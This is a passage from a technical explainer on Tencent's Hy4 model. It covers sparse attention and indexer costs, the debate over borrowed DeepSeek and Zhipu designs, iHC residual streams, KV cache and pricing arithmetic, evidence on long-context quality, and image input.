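For "opens", the index score is 1.0 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 1.8 = 2.4. For the first "The", ReLU turns −0.4 into zero, which leaves 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

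Attention now computes its own scores for the three tokens on the list, without using the index scores. If one head gives "opens" 2.0, the first "key" 1.0 and "blue" 0.0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, so the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head's output is the weighted sum of the three tokens' values. A sink of 0 adds 1 to the denominator, which lowers the weights to 0.61, 0.22 and 0.08. The gate then scales each number in the result.

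If the next layer is a shared one, it reads tokens 3, 4 and 9 again with its own queries. A full layer would score all ten tokens itself and might choose different ones.

Over the whole ten-token text, ordinary attention makes 55 comparisons per head. Limiting each token to three comparisons reduces this to 27: one for the first token, two for the second and three for each of the other eight. The indexer still scores all 55 pairs.

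### The same calculation at a million tokens

When the context is full, the last token can read 2,048 of 1,048,576 tokens, or about 0.2%. The indexer has to score all of them to find those 2,048, then do the same for the next token.

The table counts the multiplications needed to generate one token at that point, using the figures per token worked out above.

| Work | Calculation | Multiplications (billions) |
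|---|---|---|
| Attention over everything | 78 × 1,048,576 × 69,632 | 5,695 |
| Attention over 2,048 tokens | 78 × 2,048 × 69,632 | 11 |
| Indexers in all 78 layers | 78 × 1,048,576 × 4,096 | 335 |
| Indexers in 21 layers | 21 × 1,048,576 × 4,096 | 90 |
| All active parameters | one multiplication each | 49 |

Choosing the tokens therefore takes about eight times as many multiplications as reading them, even with IndexCache. It also takes more than the 49 billion multiplications for all the active parameters, a number the indexers reach at around 570,000 tokens. Running time will not follow these counts exactly, because indexers can use a less precise, faster number format and moving data in and out of memory also takes time.

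The computation needed for a long text still grows with the square of its length, because the indexers' share of it does. DSA and IndexCache together make the coefficient much smaller. Based on the first and fourth rows, the part that grows with length is about 63 times smaller than with ordinary attention.

### How the model can miss a token

In the ten-token example, one attention head might have given "shed" a score of 3.0, higher than any token on the list. The exponential of 3.0 is 20.1, and the head would then have put 64% of its weight on "shed". But the indexer ranked "shed" fourth, so attention never computes that score and the token contributes nothing. The layer cannot detect the omission, because only the indexer scored "shed".

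Hy4's token list can leave out tokens relevant to an attention head for three reasons. The indexer is much simpler than the attention it imitates, so some of its scores will be wrong. The 57 shared layers use a list from another layer's indexer. The 64 heads also share 2,048 places, which leaves only 32 per head if their relevant tokens don't overlap.

The indexer is less likely to miss a single crucial fact than that last figure suggests. If one head puts all its weight on one token, that token has 1/64, or 1.6%, of the combined attention that the indexer learns to predict under DeepSeek's training method. At most 64 tokens can have that much, so a reasonably accurate indexer will select them. The limit is a bigger problem for tasks that need a little information from each of many tokens. For example, no layer can read a column of 5,000 numbers in one step, so the model would have to add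 it up in parts.

A token left out of one selection can still be read in another. Each of the 21 full layers makes its own selection, so one step could in principle read 43,008 different tokens, or 4% of a full context. The number will be far lower if neighbouring full layers select similar tokens. These layers also select again for each new output token. Hy4 may also get a skipped token's content indirectly, through the vectors of later tokens that did read it.

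Errors should become more likely as the text gets longer, because the model selects the same number of tokens from a larger pool. It has 64 candidates for each token it selects at 128,000 tokens, the length at which DeepSeek trained its indexer, and 512 at Hy4's maximum length. Bai and colleagues measured speed at up to 200,000 tokens. Good results at those lengths are encouraging but do not show how well selection works at a million tokens.

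Compressing the model can also add errors. In their compressed versions, AngelSlim and qtum both store the indexers more precisely than most of the experts. This adds almost nothing to the model's size, because the indexers are a very small part of it.

### The dispute over borrowed design

Little of this attention design originated at Tencent. That is the main criticism in *Hy4，很好，很腾讯* (2026) ("Hy4: very good, very Tencent"), an opinion piece by 翔哥 published on the Chinese business site Huxiu the day after the preview came out. The article traces the sparse attention to DeepSeek, and IndexCache to Zhipu (as Z.ai is known in China), and says that Hy4's connections between layers also derive from a DeepSeek idea. It calls Tencent an integrator whose own work went into training data, post-training and fitting the model to its office products. The article also argues that if DeepSeek stopped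 publishing, Tencent would be left with the previous generation's designs.

In *模型架构有点儿进步,但是不多* ("The architecture has improved a bit, but not much") on Hugging Face, wikis1314 similarly credited DeepSeek with both DSA and the mixture of experts. DeepSeek did create DSA, but mixture-of-experts models existed long before DeepSeek.

Tencent's model card describes the attention design as "inspired by DeepSeek and GLM", and the model's page links to both papers. 翔哥 credits the company with honesty and good taste in choosing parts, and adds that Tencent never claimed to be defining the field.

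The criticism is accurate about the parts, and it also applies to the gate, which has a published precedent and was already used in Alibaba's Qwen3-Next. *Gated Sparse Attention* combined gating with DSA in January 2026, seven months before the preview, though there is no evidence that Tencent took the idea from that paper.

The dimensions are also close to those of earlier models. Hy4 preview and DeepSeek-V3.2 differ mainly in the number of layers and in how they divide up attention:

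| Dimension | Hy4 preview | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 78 | 61 |
| Attention heads | 64 | 128 |
| Query compression | 2,048 | 1,536 |
| Key-value compression | 512 | 512 |
| Tokens selected | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| Routed experts per layer | 256, with 8 active | 256, with 8 active |
| Expert width | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| Width of dense feed-forward network | 18,432 | 18,432 |

GLM-5 may be closer still. It has 744 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active, and Bai and colleagues ran it with the same limit of 2,048 tokens. Without the gate matrices, Hy4 would have about 762 billion parameters and 41 billion active, both within 3% of GLM-5's figures. The two models could share a template, but these similarities don't prove it, because different dimensions can produce the same totals. Settling the question would require comparing the number of layers, the vector length, the number of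 heads and the compression sizes in the two configuration files.

The practical case for using proven parts is strong. A failed pre-training run at this scale would be very expensive, and DeepSeek had already shown that sparse attention works in a large model. Existing software also needs fewer changes. vLLM's sparse-attention code for Hy4 inherits almost everything from the general version, and the low-level routines underneath could already handle attention sinks. A more original design could easily have delayed software support for people who plan to run the model.

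翔哥's warning about dependence applies more to future models than to Hy4, since DeepSeek cannot withdraw a method it has already published. The comment about old blueprints has some basis, because in April 2026 DeepSeek replaced this form of attention in its V4 models with a mechanism that vLLM describes as built for contexts of up to a million tokens. Hy4 came out half a year later with a modified version of the older mechanism.

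## How information passes between layers

For each token, Hy4 preview passes four vectors of 6,144 numbers each from layer to layer, while most language models pass one vector. Tencent calls this design identity Hyper-Connections, or iHC. It simplifies two earlier designs that extend the residual connection, a standard part of deep networks.

### The residual connection

Each layer has two sub-layers, attention and a feed-forward network. In an ordinary model, a sub-layer adds its result to the token's vector instead of replacing the vector:

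new x = x + f(x)

Here f is the sub-layer. A model with 78 layers has 156 sub-layers, so its final vector is the token's original vector plus the outputs of all 156 sub-layers.

Without the "x +", deep networks are very hard to train. Training works backwards from the prediction error and multiplies the correction at each sub-layer by that sub-layer's derivative, which measures how much its output changes when its input changes. If each of 156 sub-layers shrank the correction by 10%, less than a ten-millionth of it would reach the first one, and if each enlarged it by 10%, it would grow almost three million times. A residual connection makes the derivative 1 + f′(x), and the 1 gives the correction a direct path back to every layer.

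The drawback is that every addition has the same fixed weight. As the total grows, later additions change it less. *Hyper-Connections* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues at ByteDance, 2024) found that neighbouring layers in an ordinary model had very similar inputs, so the extra layers contributed little.

### Hyper-connections

Zhu and colleagues replaced the single vector with n parallel ones, called streams, and let the model learn how to connect them. Three equations describe one sub-layer T:

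- Read: h₀ᵀ = Aₘᵀ H
- Mix: H′ = Aᵣᵀ H
- Write: Ĥ = Bᵀ (T(h₀))ᵀ + H′

The rows of H are the n streams, and ᵀ means swapping a matrix's rows and columns. Aₘ contains n read weights, which combine the streams into one input, h₀. Aᵣ is an n × n matrix that blends the old streams. B contains n write weights, which set how much of the sub-layer's output each stream receives. The sub-layer still processes only one vector, so four streams add very little computation.

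In the better-performing version, the weights also vary from token to token, because the model adds a small correction, computed from the current streams, to each learned weight. At the start of training, the corrections are zero, the write weights are 1, and Aᵣ is the identity matrix, which leaves every stream unchanged. The network therefore starts as an ordinary residual network.

Zhu and colleagues trained models with and without hyper-connections on 500 billion tokens. In a model with about one billion parameters, four streams lowered the loss (the error in next-token prediction) from 2.811 to 2.781. Eight streams lowered it only slightly more, to 2.778, and a single stream with learned weights was slightly worse than the ordinary model. In a model with seven billion parameters, hyper-connections lowered the loss from 2.581 to 2.559. In a mixture-of-experts model of similar size, training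 progressed 1.8 times as fast with them, and the score on ARC-Challenge, a science test, rose from 41.8 to 47.8.

### Limiting the mixing matrix

The mixing step weakens the direct path that makes residual connections work. A stream's original content passes through one mixing matrix after another, and their effects multiply. If each of 156 matrices amplified the content by 5%, it would end up about 2,000 times larger.

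Zhu and colleagues saw no sudden jumps in loss in models of up to seven billion parameters. *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports a sudden jump at around 12,000 training steps when DeepSeek tested the method on a 27-billion-parameter model. The combined mixing matrices amplified signals by up to 3,000 times.

DeepSeek's solution, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), requires the mixing matrix to be doubly stochastic, meaning that no entry is negative and every row and column adds up to 1. Each new stream is then a weighted average of the old ones, and mixing leaves the sum of the streams unchanged. The product of two doubly stochastic matrices is also doubly stochastic, so both properties hold at any depth.

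To get a matrix of this kind for four streams, the model computes 16 numbers, makes them positive with an exponential function, then rescales the columns and rows in turn. DeepSeek repeats this rescaling, called Sinkhorn–Knopp, 20 times. The result is approximate, but the largest amplification in the 27-billion-parameter model fell to about 1.6. The model's final loss was 0.021 lower than with ordinary residual connections. On BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it scored 51.0, compared with 48.9 with unconstrained hyper-connections and 43.8 with ordinary residual connections. DeepSeek later used mHC in its V4 models, as *DeepSeek-V4* describes.

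### How iHC works in Hy4

Tencent's model card for the preview contains one sentence on iHC and lists four residual streams. The commentator 翔哥, whose Huxiu article criticised Hy4's borrowed design, described iHC as mHC without the Sinkhorn step and with the mixing fixed to the identity. The code supports this. vLLM's version for Hy4 does the following at each sub-layer:

1. It joins the four streams into one list of 24,576 numbers and rescales it.
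2. A matrix of 24,576 × 8 parameters turns the list into eight numbers, four for reading and four for writing.
3. After a learned scaling and shift, a sigmoid function turns these into read weights between 0 and 1 and write weights between 0 and, by default, 2.
4. The weighted sum of the streams goes through the usual normalisation and then the sub-layer.
5. Each stream keeps its old content and adds the sub-layer's output, multiplied by its own write weight.

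With a for the read weights and b for the write weights, the update is:

new xᵢ = xᵢ + bᵢ × f(a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + a₃x₃ + a₄x₄)

A comment in the code confirms that there is no mixing. The matrix size is stronger evidence, because mHC would need 24 outputs instead of eight, so Tencent's weights would not fit. In the comments, iHC stands for "independent" rather than "identity" Hyper-Connections, but both names describe the same calculation. *Chimera* (Ge, Jiang et al., 2026), published a month before Hy4 preview came out, gives the same equations for an image and video model from Adobe.

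翔哥's description needs a small qualification, because iHC still satisfies DeepSeek's constraint. The identity matrix is doubly stochastic, so iHC needs no procedure to enforce the constraint.

Information can move from one stream to another only through a sub-layer that reads the first and writes to the second. Each stream is a running total of the same 156 sub-layer outputs, with different weights. If attention in layer 10 writes its output to stream 1 with a weight of 1.8 and to stream 2 with a weight of 0.2, a later sub-layer that reads mainly stream 2 will receive little of that output. With an ordinary residual connection, every later sub-layer would receive it at full strength.

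All four streams start as copies of the token's vector. The code initializes the read weights to about 1/4 and the write weights to about 1, so the model starts out very close to an ordinary residual network. Tencent's training code presumably does the same. After the last layer, another set of learned weights merges the streams into one vector, whereas Adobe's model simply averages them.

Tencent has not published the learned weights' typical values or how different the four streams become. The model card and code describe only the preview, but Hy4 very probably kept iHC, because changing the connections would require retraining much of the model.

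### A two-stream example

Suppose there are two streams, with stream 1 holding the single number 4 and stream 2 holding 2. Both read weights are 0.5, so the sub-layer's input is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 3. Suppose its output is 2 and the write weights are 1 and 0.5. Stream 1 then gains 1 × 2 = 2, and stream 2 gains 0.5 × 2 = 1. The three designs differ only in the mixing.

In the example of unconstrained hyper-connections, each stream's new value is 1.2 times its old value plus 0.3 times the other stream's. These weights add up to 1.5, and dividing them by 1.5 gives 0.8 and 0.2, which meet the mHC constraint. With iHC, the weights are 1 and 0. The last column shows what the original values of 4 and 2 would become after ten rounds of mixing if nothing new were written to the streams.

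| Design | After mixing | After writing | Ten rounds of mixing only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyper-connections | 5.4 and 3.6 | 7.4 and 4.6 | 173.3 and 172.6 |
| mHC | 3.6 and 2.4 | 5.6 and 3.4 | 3.01 and 2.99 |
| iHC | 4 and 2 | 6 and 3 | 4 and 2 |

For example, with mHC, stream 1 is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.6 after mixing and 3.6 + 2 = 5.6 after writing.

The unconstrained streams grow out of control. The mHC streams keep their sum of 6 but become almost identical, which would defeat the purpose of having several. iHC avoids both problems. A trained mHC model can keep its streams distinct by learning to mix them very little, and DeepSeek's seems to do so.

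### The cost of four streams

The main drawback of hyper-connections is memory traffic, the data a chip moves between its memory and its processors. Xie and colleagues count this traffic per token for each sub-layer. With a vector length of C, an ordinary residual connection reads 2C numbers and writes C. Hyper-connections with n streams read (5n + 1)C and write (3n + 1)C, plus a few small terms. With four streams, reads and writes total about 34C, compared with 3C for an ordinary residual connection.

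Combining several steps into one GPU program, or kernel, avoids moving the same data repeatedly. By the same count, DeepSeek's combined kernels for mHC move 18C. iHC moves 14C if the chip loads the streams once for reading and once for writing. The table uses C = 6,144 and two bytes per number.

| Design | Numbers moved per sub-layer | Data per token, 156 sub-layers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary residual connection | 18,432 | 5.8 MB |
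| Hyper-connections, separate steps | 208,896 | 65 MB |
| mHC, combined kernels | 110,592 | 35 MB |
| iHC, combined kernels | 86,016 | 27 MB |

When the model generates a token for a single user, 27 MB of stream data is negligible compared with the roughly 49 GB of active parameters that the chips must also read in the FP8 version. Stream data matters more when the model reads a long prompt, because many tokens share each load of the parameters but each has its own streams. A prompt of 1,048,576 tokens would move about 28 TB of stream data, compared with 6 TB for an ordinary residual connection.

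iHC's advantage over mHC here is modest, and most of it comes from loading the streams once instead of twice before each sub-layer, which an mHC kernel might also manage. The clearer saving is in simplicity, since iHC has no mixing matrix to compute and no Sinkhorn–Knopp rounds. DeepSeek's mHC, even after optimisation, added 6.7% to training time. Tencent has published no equivalent figure for iHC.

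In vLLM, the standard code runs 20 kernels before each sub-layer and five after it. An optional package replaces each group with a single kernel, but it requires an NVIDIA Blackwell chip. When the layers are split across machines, vLLM has to send all four streams to the next machine, which is twice as much data as in its single-stream mode. The streams do not enlarge the KV cache, the stored record of earlier tokens, because attention stores only what it computes from the merged input.

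### Does removing the mixing do any harm?

In DeepSeek's preliminary experiments with unconstrained hyper-connections, Xie and colleagues first made only the mixing matrix learnable and kept the read and write weights fixed. This lowered the loss by 0.022. Adding learnable read weights increased the reduction to 0.025, and adding learnable write weights as well increased it to 0.027. They concluded that exchange between streams matters most, and rejected a fixed identity matrix because it prevents that exchange. But they did not test learned reading and writing without mixing, which is the design Tencent chose. Better reading and writing might also produce part of the gain they credit to mixing.

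The original paper also does not separate the effects of the read weights and the mixing matrix. Zhu and colleagues froze both together in their one-billion-parameter model and lost 0.021 of the 0.030 improvement.

In *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues at Huawei (2026) examined a trained model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and found that its last 21 layers hardly mix the streams. Replacing the mixing matrices in those layers with the identity raised perplexity, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next token, by 1.9% and left the average score on six tests unchanged. Doing the same in the first 22 layers raised perplexity by 41%. This is only weak evidence against iHC, because the model had learned to rely on those matrices and the researchers did not retrain it. A model trained without mixing could learn to pass the same information through its sub-layers.

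Training experiments are more favourable to iHC. *Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning* (2026) started mHC from four different mixing matrices while adapting an existing model. After 3,000 steps, the losses were similar and all four matrices had moved back towards the identity. *oHC* (2026) found iHC slightly better than mHC in a direct comparison, with streams that stayed more distinct. It still treats iHC's lack of mixing as a weakness and proposes replacing the identity with rotations, which mix streams without shrinking their differences.

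Tencent seems to have drawn on a Chinese article that reached the same conclusion when making this choice. BestHub's *Identity Constraint Beats DeepSeek mHC After 150B Tokens*, apparently a repost of that article, reports that the identity matrix consistently outperformed mHC in models with 1.7 billion and 8 billion parameters. The article is weaker evidence than the research papers.

On the preview's Hugging Face page, the user gl12b noted that the model card cited the article *关于你的deepseek mHC可能不需要"m"* and asked why Tencent had chosen iHC. Someone evidently from Tencent's team replied that iHC and mHC had performed about equally well and been similarly stable, both in direct comparisons and in a "scaling ladder", a series of models of increasing size. The team chose iHC because it was simpler and lighter. The reply included no scores, model sizes or amounts of training data.

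Even with those numbers, the comparison would only show that iHC is about as good as mHC. Tencent has not shown what iHC adds in Hy4. That would require training otherwise identical models with iHC and with ordinary residual connections. The scaling ladder may have included such runs at smaller sizes. Other researchers could use the downloadable weights to measure how Hy4 uses its four streams, as Zhao and colleagues did for DeepSeek's model, but the weights wouldn't show how well Hy4 would have performed with only one stream.

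## Using the million-token context window

Tencent set Hy4's maximum context length at 1,048,576 tokens, but a service that runs the model may allow fewer. There is little public evidence on how long the input can be before answers become unreliable.

### What services allow

The service limits below are for Hy4 preview. OpenRouter passes requests to several hosting companies, and its two listings, *hy4 preview* and *Tencent: Hy4 preview*, give different output limits. The reseller haimaker.ai gives the lower one in its *Hy4 preview*. The other rows are for people who run the model themselves and come from the vLLM and vLLM-Ascend guides.

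| Service or setup | Context window | Most output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | 1,048,576 | 64,000 or 262,144 |
| haimaker.ai | 1,048,576 | 64,000 |
| vLLM, eight AMD MI355X chips | 262,144 verified; also starts at 1,048,576 | – |
| vLLM, eight AMD MI325X chips | 139,264 verified | – |
| vLLM-Ascend, two machines with 16 Huawei chips each | 96,000 | – |

"Verified" here means that vLLM's developers ran the model with the window set to that length, not that they tested its accuracy at that length. The guide's only accuracy figure, 96.8% on GSM8K, comes from a server with a 262,144-token window, but GSM8K's school arithmetic problems are a few sentences long, so the figure doesn't measure accuracy on long inputs.

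Reserving 64,000 tokens of the window for output leaves 984,576 for the prompt, and reserving 262,144 leaves 786,432. Vercel's *hy4 preview* notes that reasoning usually counts as output, so with a 64,000-token output limit, a model that uses 60,000 tokens for reasoning has 4,000 left for its answer.

At three quarters of a word per token, the full window holds about 1,570 pages of English at 500 words a page, or 2,620 paperback pages at 300 words a page. It holds about 105,000 lines of code at 10 tokens per line, or 70,000 at 15. Long variable names, deep indentation and data files can raise the number of tokens per line, so it is safer to count tokens with Hy4's tokenizer before relying on these estimates.

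### The KV cache

The KV cache saves the software from processing the whole text again for each new token. It has to cover every earlier token, even though a layer reads at most 2,048 at a time, because processing a later token may require any of them.

Hy4 stores 512 compressed numbers and 64 position numbers per token in each layer. At two bytes per number, that makes:

(512 + 64) × 78 × 2 = 89,856 bytes per token

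A full window therefore takes 89,856 × 1,048,576 bytes, or 94.2 GB. Tencent's card lists the 512 but not the 64, which comes from a DeepSeek-V3.2 configuration file on Hugging Face. Hy4's own value should be in the "qk_rope_head_dim" field of its configuration file. If that value is 128, the cache would be 11% larger.

The indexer needs a cache of its own, with one 128-number key per token. Only the 21 layers that run an indexer should need one:

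128 × 21 × 2 = 5,376 bytes per token

The indexer keys add 5.6 GB for a full window, bringing the total to 99.9 GB. They would take 20.9 GB if every layer had an indexer, so IndexCache saves memory as well as time.

The next table compares this with two other designs. The Hy3 row uses 80 layers, as listed in vLLM's *Hy3 Usage Guide*, and 2,048 stored numbers per layer. The last row shows a design in which each of Hy4's 64 heads has its own uncompressed key and value. The user counts assume 1,000 GB of free memory and one copy of each user's cache.

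| Design | Per token | 1,048,576 tokens | Full-length users in 1,000 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4, one byte per number | 47.6 KB | 49.9 GB | 20 |
| Hy4, two bytes per number | 95.2 KB | 99.9 GB | 10 |
| Hy3's attention | 328 KB | 344 GB | 2 |
| Uncompressed attention | 5,112 KB | 5,360 GB | 0 |

One-byte formats also store scaling factors and may keep some numbers at higher precision, so the first row is slightly too low. Shorter conversations take proportionally less memory, and the same 1,000 GB would hold the caches of 80 users with 131,072 tokens each at two bytes per number. Hy3's cache takes 86 GB at its limit of 262,144 tokens, almost as much as Hy4's takes at four times that length.

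vLLM's guide allows a rough check of this arithmetic. On eight MI355X chips, the preview's FP8 version has room for 1.21 requests of full length, which is about 121 GB of cache. That seems far too little, because the eight chips have 2,304 GB between them and the weights take up less than half of it.

The likely explanation is that every chip needs its own copy of the cache. In this setup, vLLM divides the attention heads among the chips, but all the heads share the same 576 numbers. Each chip has 288 GB, of which vLLM is allowed to use 92%. The weights took 109 GiB (117 GB) per chip on the related MI325X. That leaves about 148 GB per chip, enough for one 121 GB copy and some working memory. For a server like this, the figure to look up in the table is therefore the free memory on one chip, not the machine's total. Software that assigns different users to different chips can avoid the duplication.

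### The price of a long prompt

Tencent kept the preview's prices when it launched Hy4, according to Caijing's *腾讯混元发布新一代大语言模型 Hy4* (2026). A million input tokens cost 6 yuan, or 0.3 yuan if they are already cached, and a million output tokens cost 18 yuan. A prompt that filled the window would cost 6.29 yuan uncached and 0.31 yuan fully cached. An answer of 10,000 tokens would add 0.18 yuan.

These amounts are small for a single question but add up quickly for an agent, a program that lets the model work through a task in many steps. The model keeps no memory between requests, so the agent resends the whole history at every step. Suppose the first prompt has 20,000 tokens and each step adds 5,000 more, mostly files and tool results. By the hundredth step, the prompt has 515,000 tokens, and the agent has sent 26.75 million in total.

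- Without caching, the input costs 26.75 × 6 = 160.50 yuan.
- With caching, the 515,000 new tokens cost 3.09 yuan and the 26.235 million repeated ones cost 7.87 yuan, for a total of 10.96 yuan.

Caching makes this task almost 15 times cheaper, but the repeated tokens end up costing more than the new ones. Once the history passes 100,000 tokens, rereading it at the cached price costs more than 5,000 new tokens at the full price, so shortening an agent's history still saves money.

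The discount applies only to the part of a new prompt that exactly matches the beginning of an earlier one. Each token's cache entries depend on the tokens before it, so if a date in the first line changes, everything after it must be recomputed. Agents can keep the discount by adding new material at the end and leaving earlier text unchanged. The cache must also still exist, and hosts may delete it to free space because the cache for one full-length prompt takes up to 100 GB.

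The choice of host matters for the same reason. OpenRouter lists six hosts for the preview, and a cache at one can't be used at another. CloudPrice's *hy4 preview*, a price comparison, lists a cached price of about 4 US cents per million tokens for three services but no cached price for Novita's service through Hugging Face. If that means Novita offers no discount, input for the hundred-step task would cost about $22 there, compared with $1.50 at the OpenRouter price in the same table.

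### Evidence on quality at length

Tencent has claimed better long-context performance but published little evidence for it. Its launch announcement mentions "major improvements" in long-context comprehension but gives no length, task or score. TechNode found a similar claim on Tencent's GitHub page when the weights came out. The preview's results on Hugging Face cover science questions, programming and the use of skills, and none of those tests is designed to measure reading at different lengths. The one number Tencent linked to context length concerns speed. The preview helped optimise the software that runs it, which raised throughput by 31.8%, and IT168 reported steady gains "across different context lengths" without naming the lengths.

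The most direct outside test is informal. The day after the preview's release, 骁云 published *腾讯混元Hy4 preview首发实测* (2026) in the Chinese technology outlet 光子星球. The test used Liu Cixin's *Three-Body* trilogy and a company's annual report, about 930,000 tokens in all. The model had to identify the chapters in which the character Luo Ji mentions the "dark forest", give at least five passages, and say whether the report's section on investment strategy contained similar language about cautious observation.

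The preview took about nine minutes. It listed eight passages by chapter, found that the phrase "dark forest" does not occur in the annual report, and identified some similarly cautious wording there. 骁云 concluded that the million-token window was real.

The result is encouraging, but it isn't enough to support that conclusion. The trilogy is famous, so the model had probably read a lot about it in training and could have answered partly from memory. The test also ran in WorkBuddy, Tencent's office assistant, which can run code on uploaded files. In another of the article's tests, the preview used Python there to read a spreadsheet. A text search for "dark forest" would find the passages without the model reading 930,000 tokens. The article also doesn't give the number of passages the model missed.

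The article also shows a sign of careless checking. For a separate test at about 40,000 tokens, 骁云 chose a paper on predicting molecular properties with graph neural networks. The answer in the article describes a benchmark for research integrity in language models, yet the article calls it accurate after a manual check. Either the article misdescribes the paper or the preview's answer was badly wrong.

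翔哥, the critic of Hy4's borrowed design, listed long-context work with tools among the preview's strengths and called consistency over long chains of reasoning its weakest point. The evidence for that weakness is Tencent's admission that the preview reasons for too long and checks its work too often. This fault concerns the text the model writes, so a model could have it and still read long documents well, but an agent needs to read long documents well and stay consistent over long chains of reasoning.

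Hy3 preview has scores on a recognised test, Artificial Analysis's long-context reasoning benchmark. The model directory Design for Online gives 54.7% in *Tencent: Hy3 preview (free)* and 33.7% in *Tencent: Hy3 preview*. The second page also lists much lower scores for science and general knowledge, so it probably shows the model with reasoning switched off. If so, reasoning adds 21 percentage points on this test, and anyone comparing long-context scores needs to know the setting. The test fits within Hy3's window of 262,144 tokens, so a Hy4 score on it would not measure how well the model uses the upper three quarters of its own window.

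Good results on documents may not carry over to agents. *HySparse2* (2026), a paper on another sparse-attention design (the "Hy" is for "hybrid"), found that as the context grew, perplexity fell on words that depend on distant context but rose on agents' work histories. It fell in the first case because the model had more relevant material to use. The paper's explanation for the rise is that the extra turns and tool outputs make the evidence the model needs harder to find.

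### How Tencent extended the window

Tencent has disclosed very little about how it extended the window from Hy3's 262,144 tokens (the "256,000" or "256K" in most reports). The preview's card lists model size, training data and context length as the three things the company "scaled", and the August announcement says much the same, but neither describes how the window was extended.

With Hy3's attention, a million tokens would need 344 GB of cache per user. The new attention design explains how Tencent could support the longer window, but not how the model learned to use that much text. Developers usually train on short texts first, then continue on longer ones and rescale the numbers that encode position. The DeepSeek-V3.2 configuration file lists an original length of 4,096 tokens and a maximum of 163,840, a 40-fold extension. Hy4's file may contain similar fields, which could show how far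 Tencent stretched the position encoding, but not how many long documents it trained on or how long they were.

A million-token limit doesn't imply training on million-token texts. In *Hierarchical Sparse Attention Done Right*, Hu, Wei and colleagues (2026) added a new kind of sparse attention to an existing open model, Olmo 3, and trained it on another 50 billion tokens, with a training length of 8,000 tokens. On RULER, a set of synthetic retrieval and reasoning tasks, which they ran at up to a million tokens, the model performed well far beyond its training length. Several of the researchers work on Tencent's Hy team, but their attention design differs from the one on Hy4's model card, and nothing published connects the two.

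### Testing the model at several lengths

With so little published, anyone who needs Hy4 for long inputs should test it on material like their own. A useful test keeps the questions the same and changes only the amount of surrounding text:

1. Choose private or very recent documents. Ask every question once without them, and drop any that the model answers correctly, since it may know the answer from training.
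2. Build versions of 32,000, 128,000, 256,000, 512,000 and 900,000 tokens. The middle one is close to Hy3's limit. For an agent, pad them with real tool outputs and old conversation turns instead of clean prose.
3. Spread the relevant passages from near the start to near the end, in similar proportions at each length.
4. Send the text directly through the API, without file search or code tools. Keep the host and reasoning setting fixed, and compare the input token count on the bill with your own, in case the host cuts long prompts short.
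5. Score each kind of question separately.

Some kinds of question get harder faster than others. Finding one distinctive fact is the easiest. It is harder to pick the right one of several near-identical facts, such as the third of five revised delivery dates, or to combine two facts that are far apart. The model is likely to fail first at totalling hundreds of scattered entries, because each selection is limited to 2,048 tokens.

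A test of Hy4 on long documents should include some questions that the text doesn't answer. On Artificial Analysis's test of knowledge and reliability, Hy4 gave an answer in 89% of the cases where it didn't know the correct one, according to DoNews's *腾讯混元Hy4去同福客栈打工，干得怎么样？* (2026). The Artificial Analysis test doesn't involve long documents, but a model that answers when it doesn't know may well invent a clause that a contract does not contain.

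Small tests can mislead, especially at the temperature of 0.9 that Tencent recommends for the preview, which makes answers vary from run to run. If the true success rate is 90%, the measured rate will typically be off by about 7 percentage points with 20 questions and 3 with 100. With either number of questions, a drop from 90% to 85% between two context lengths could easily be due to chance.

A hundred questions at each of the five lengths would use 183 million input tokens and cost about 1,100 yuan at the full price. Asking 20 questions about each of five documents per length, with the question always at the end, would allow most of the input to be read from the cache and reduce the input cost to about 107 yuan.

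## Image and video input

Hy4 takes text, images and video as input but outputs only text. Its specification list includes a vision transformer for reading images but no component for generating them. Local Model Watch's *Tencent Hy4-flashシリーズ公開* (2026), which summarises the model card of the smaller Hy4 flash, also lists text as that model's only output. Hy4's list has no audio encoder either, so the model probably processes a video's frames but not its soundtrack. Image and video input is new since the preview, which Willison described as text-only.

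Hy4 can make pictures indirectly, by writing code that draws them. In a test by the Chinese technology outlet APPSO, which had early access, Hy4 produced an animated film of a rainy Tokyo crossing from one prompt. The film was a single HTML file, with all the artwork drawn in code. 凤凰网 carried the test on launch day.

### One picture's path through the model

Tencent's list names the parts but not every detail of how they fit together. In the usual design, a picture goes through five steps:

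1. The software that runs the model resizes the picture if necessary and cuts it into small square patches. A patch of 16 × 16 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, is a list of 768 numbers.
2. A matrix turns each patch into a vector, and the vision transformer passes all the vectors through its own stack of layers. In the backbone, a token can read only earlier tokens, but in a vision transformer every patch can normally read every other patch.
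3. The adapter converts the results into vectors of 6,144 numbers, the backbone's width. Many models also merge each square of four neighbouring patches into one vector at this point, to save tokens.
4. The software inserts these vectors into the prompt at the picture's position, between the vectors of the surrounding text.
5. The backbone processes the whole sequence. Image vectors pass through the same attention, routers and experts as text.

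Image tokens have no entries in the 120,832-token vocabulary, so the prompt needs something to mark their place. vLLM's *hunyuan vision* code, written for an earlier Tencent vision model, uses three special tokens in a row, apparently to open the image, stand for its content and close it. The code also gives image tokens separate position numbers for width, height and time. Without these numbers, the backbone would receive the patches as a single sequence and have to infer which ones were above others. Hy4 may do both in the same way, but the older code is only weak evidence of that.

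The origin of Hy4's 1.23-billion-parameter vision transformer is also unclear. Hy4 flash uses a modified version of SigLIP2-So400m-Patch16-Res512, a network that Google trained largely by matching images with text. "So400m" refers to its roughly 400 million parameters, which fits the 0.43 billion on Hy4 flash's card. Hy4's is nearly three times as large, so it must be a different network. It could be based on the largest SigLIP 2 model, which has about a billion parameters, or on Tencent's own work. Tencent's *HunyuanVision*, the GitHub page for a vision model from October 2025, lists a separate "Hunyuan-ViT" among its planned releases.

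The adapter is probably tiny by comparison. Suppose the vision transformer's vectors have 1,536 numbers, a typical width for its size, and the adapter joins four of them into one list of 6,144. Two matrices of 6,144 × 6,144 would then have 75.5 million parameters in total, about 0.01% of the backbone's total.

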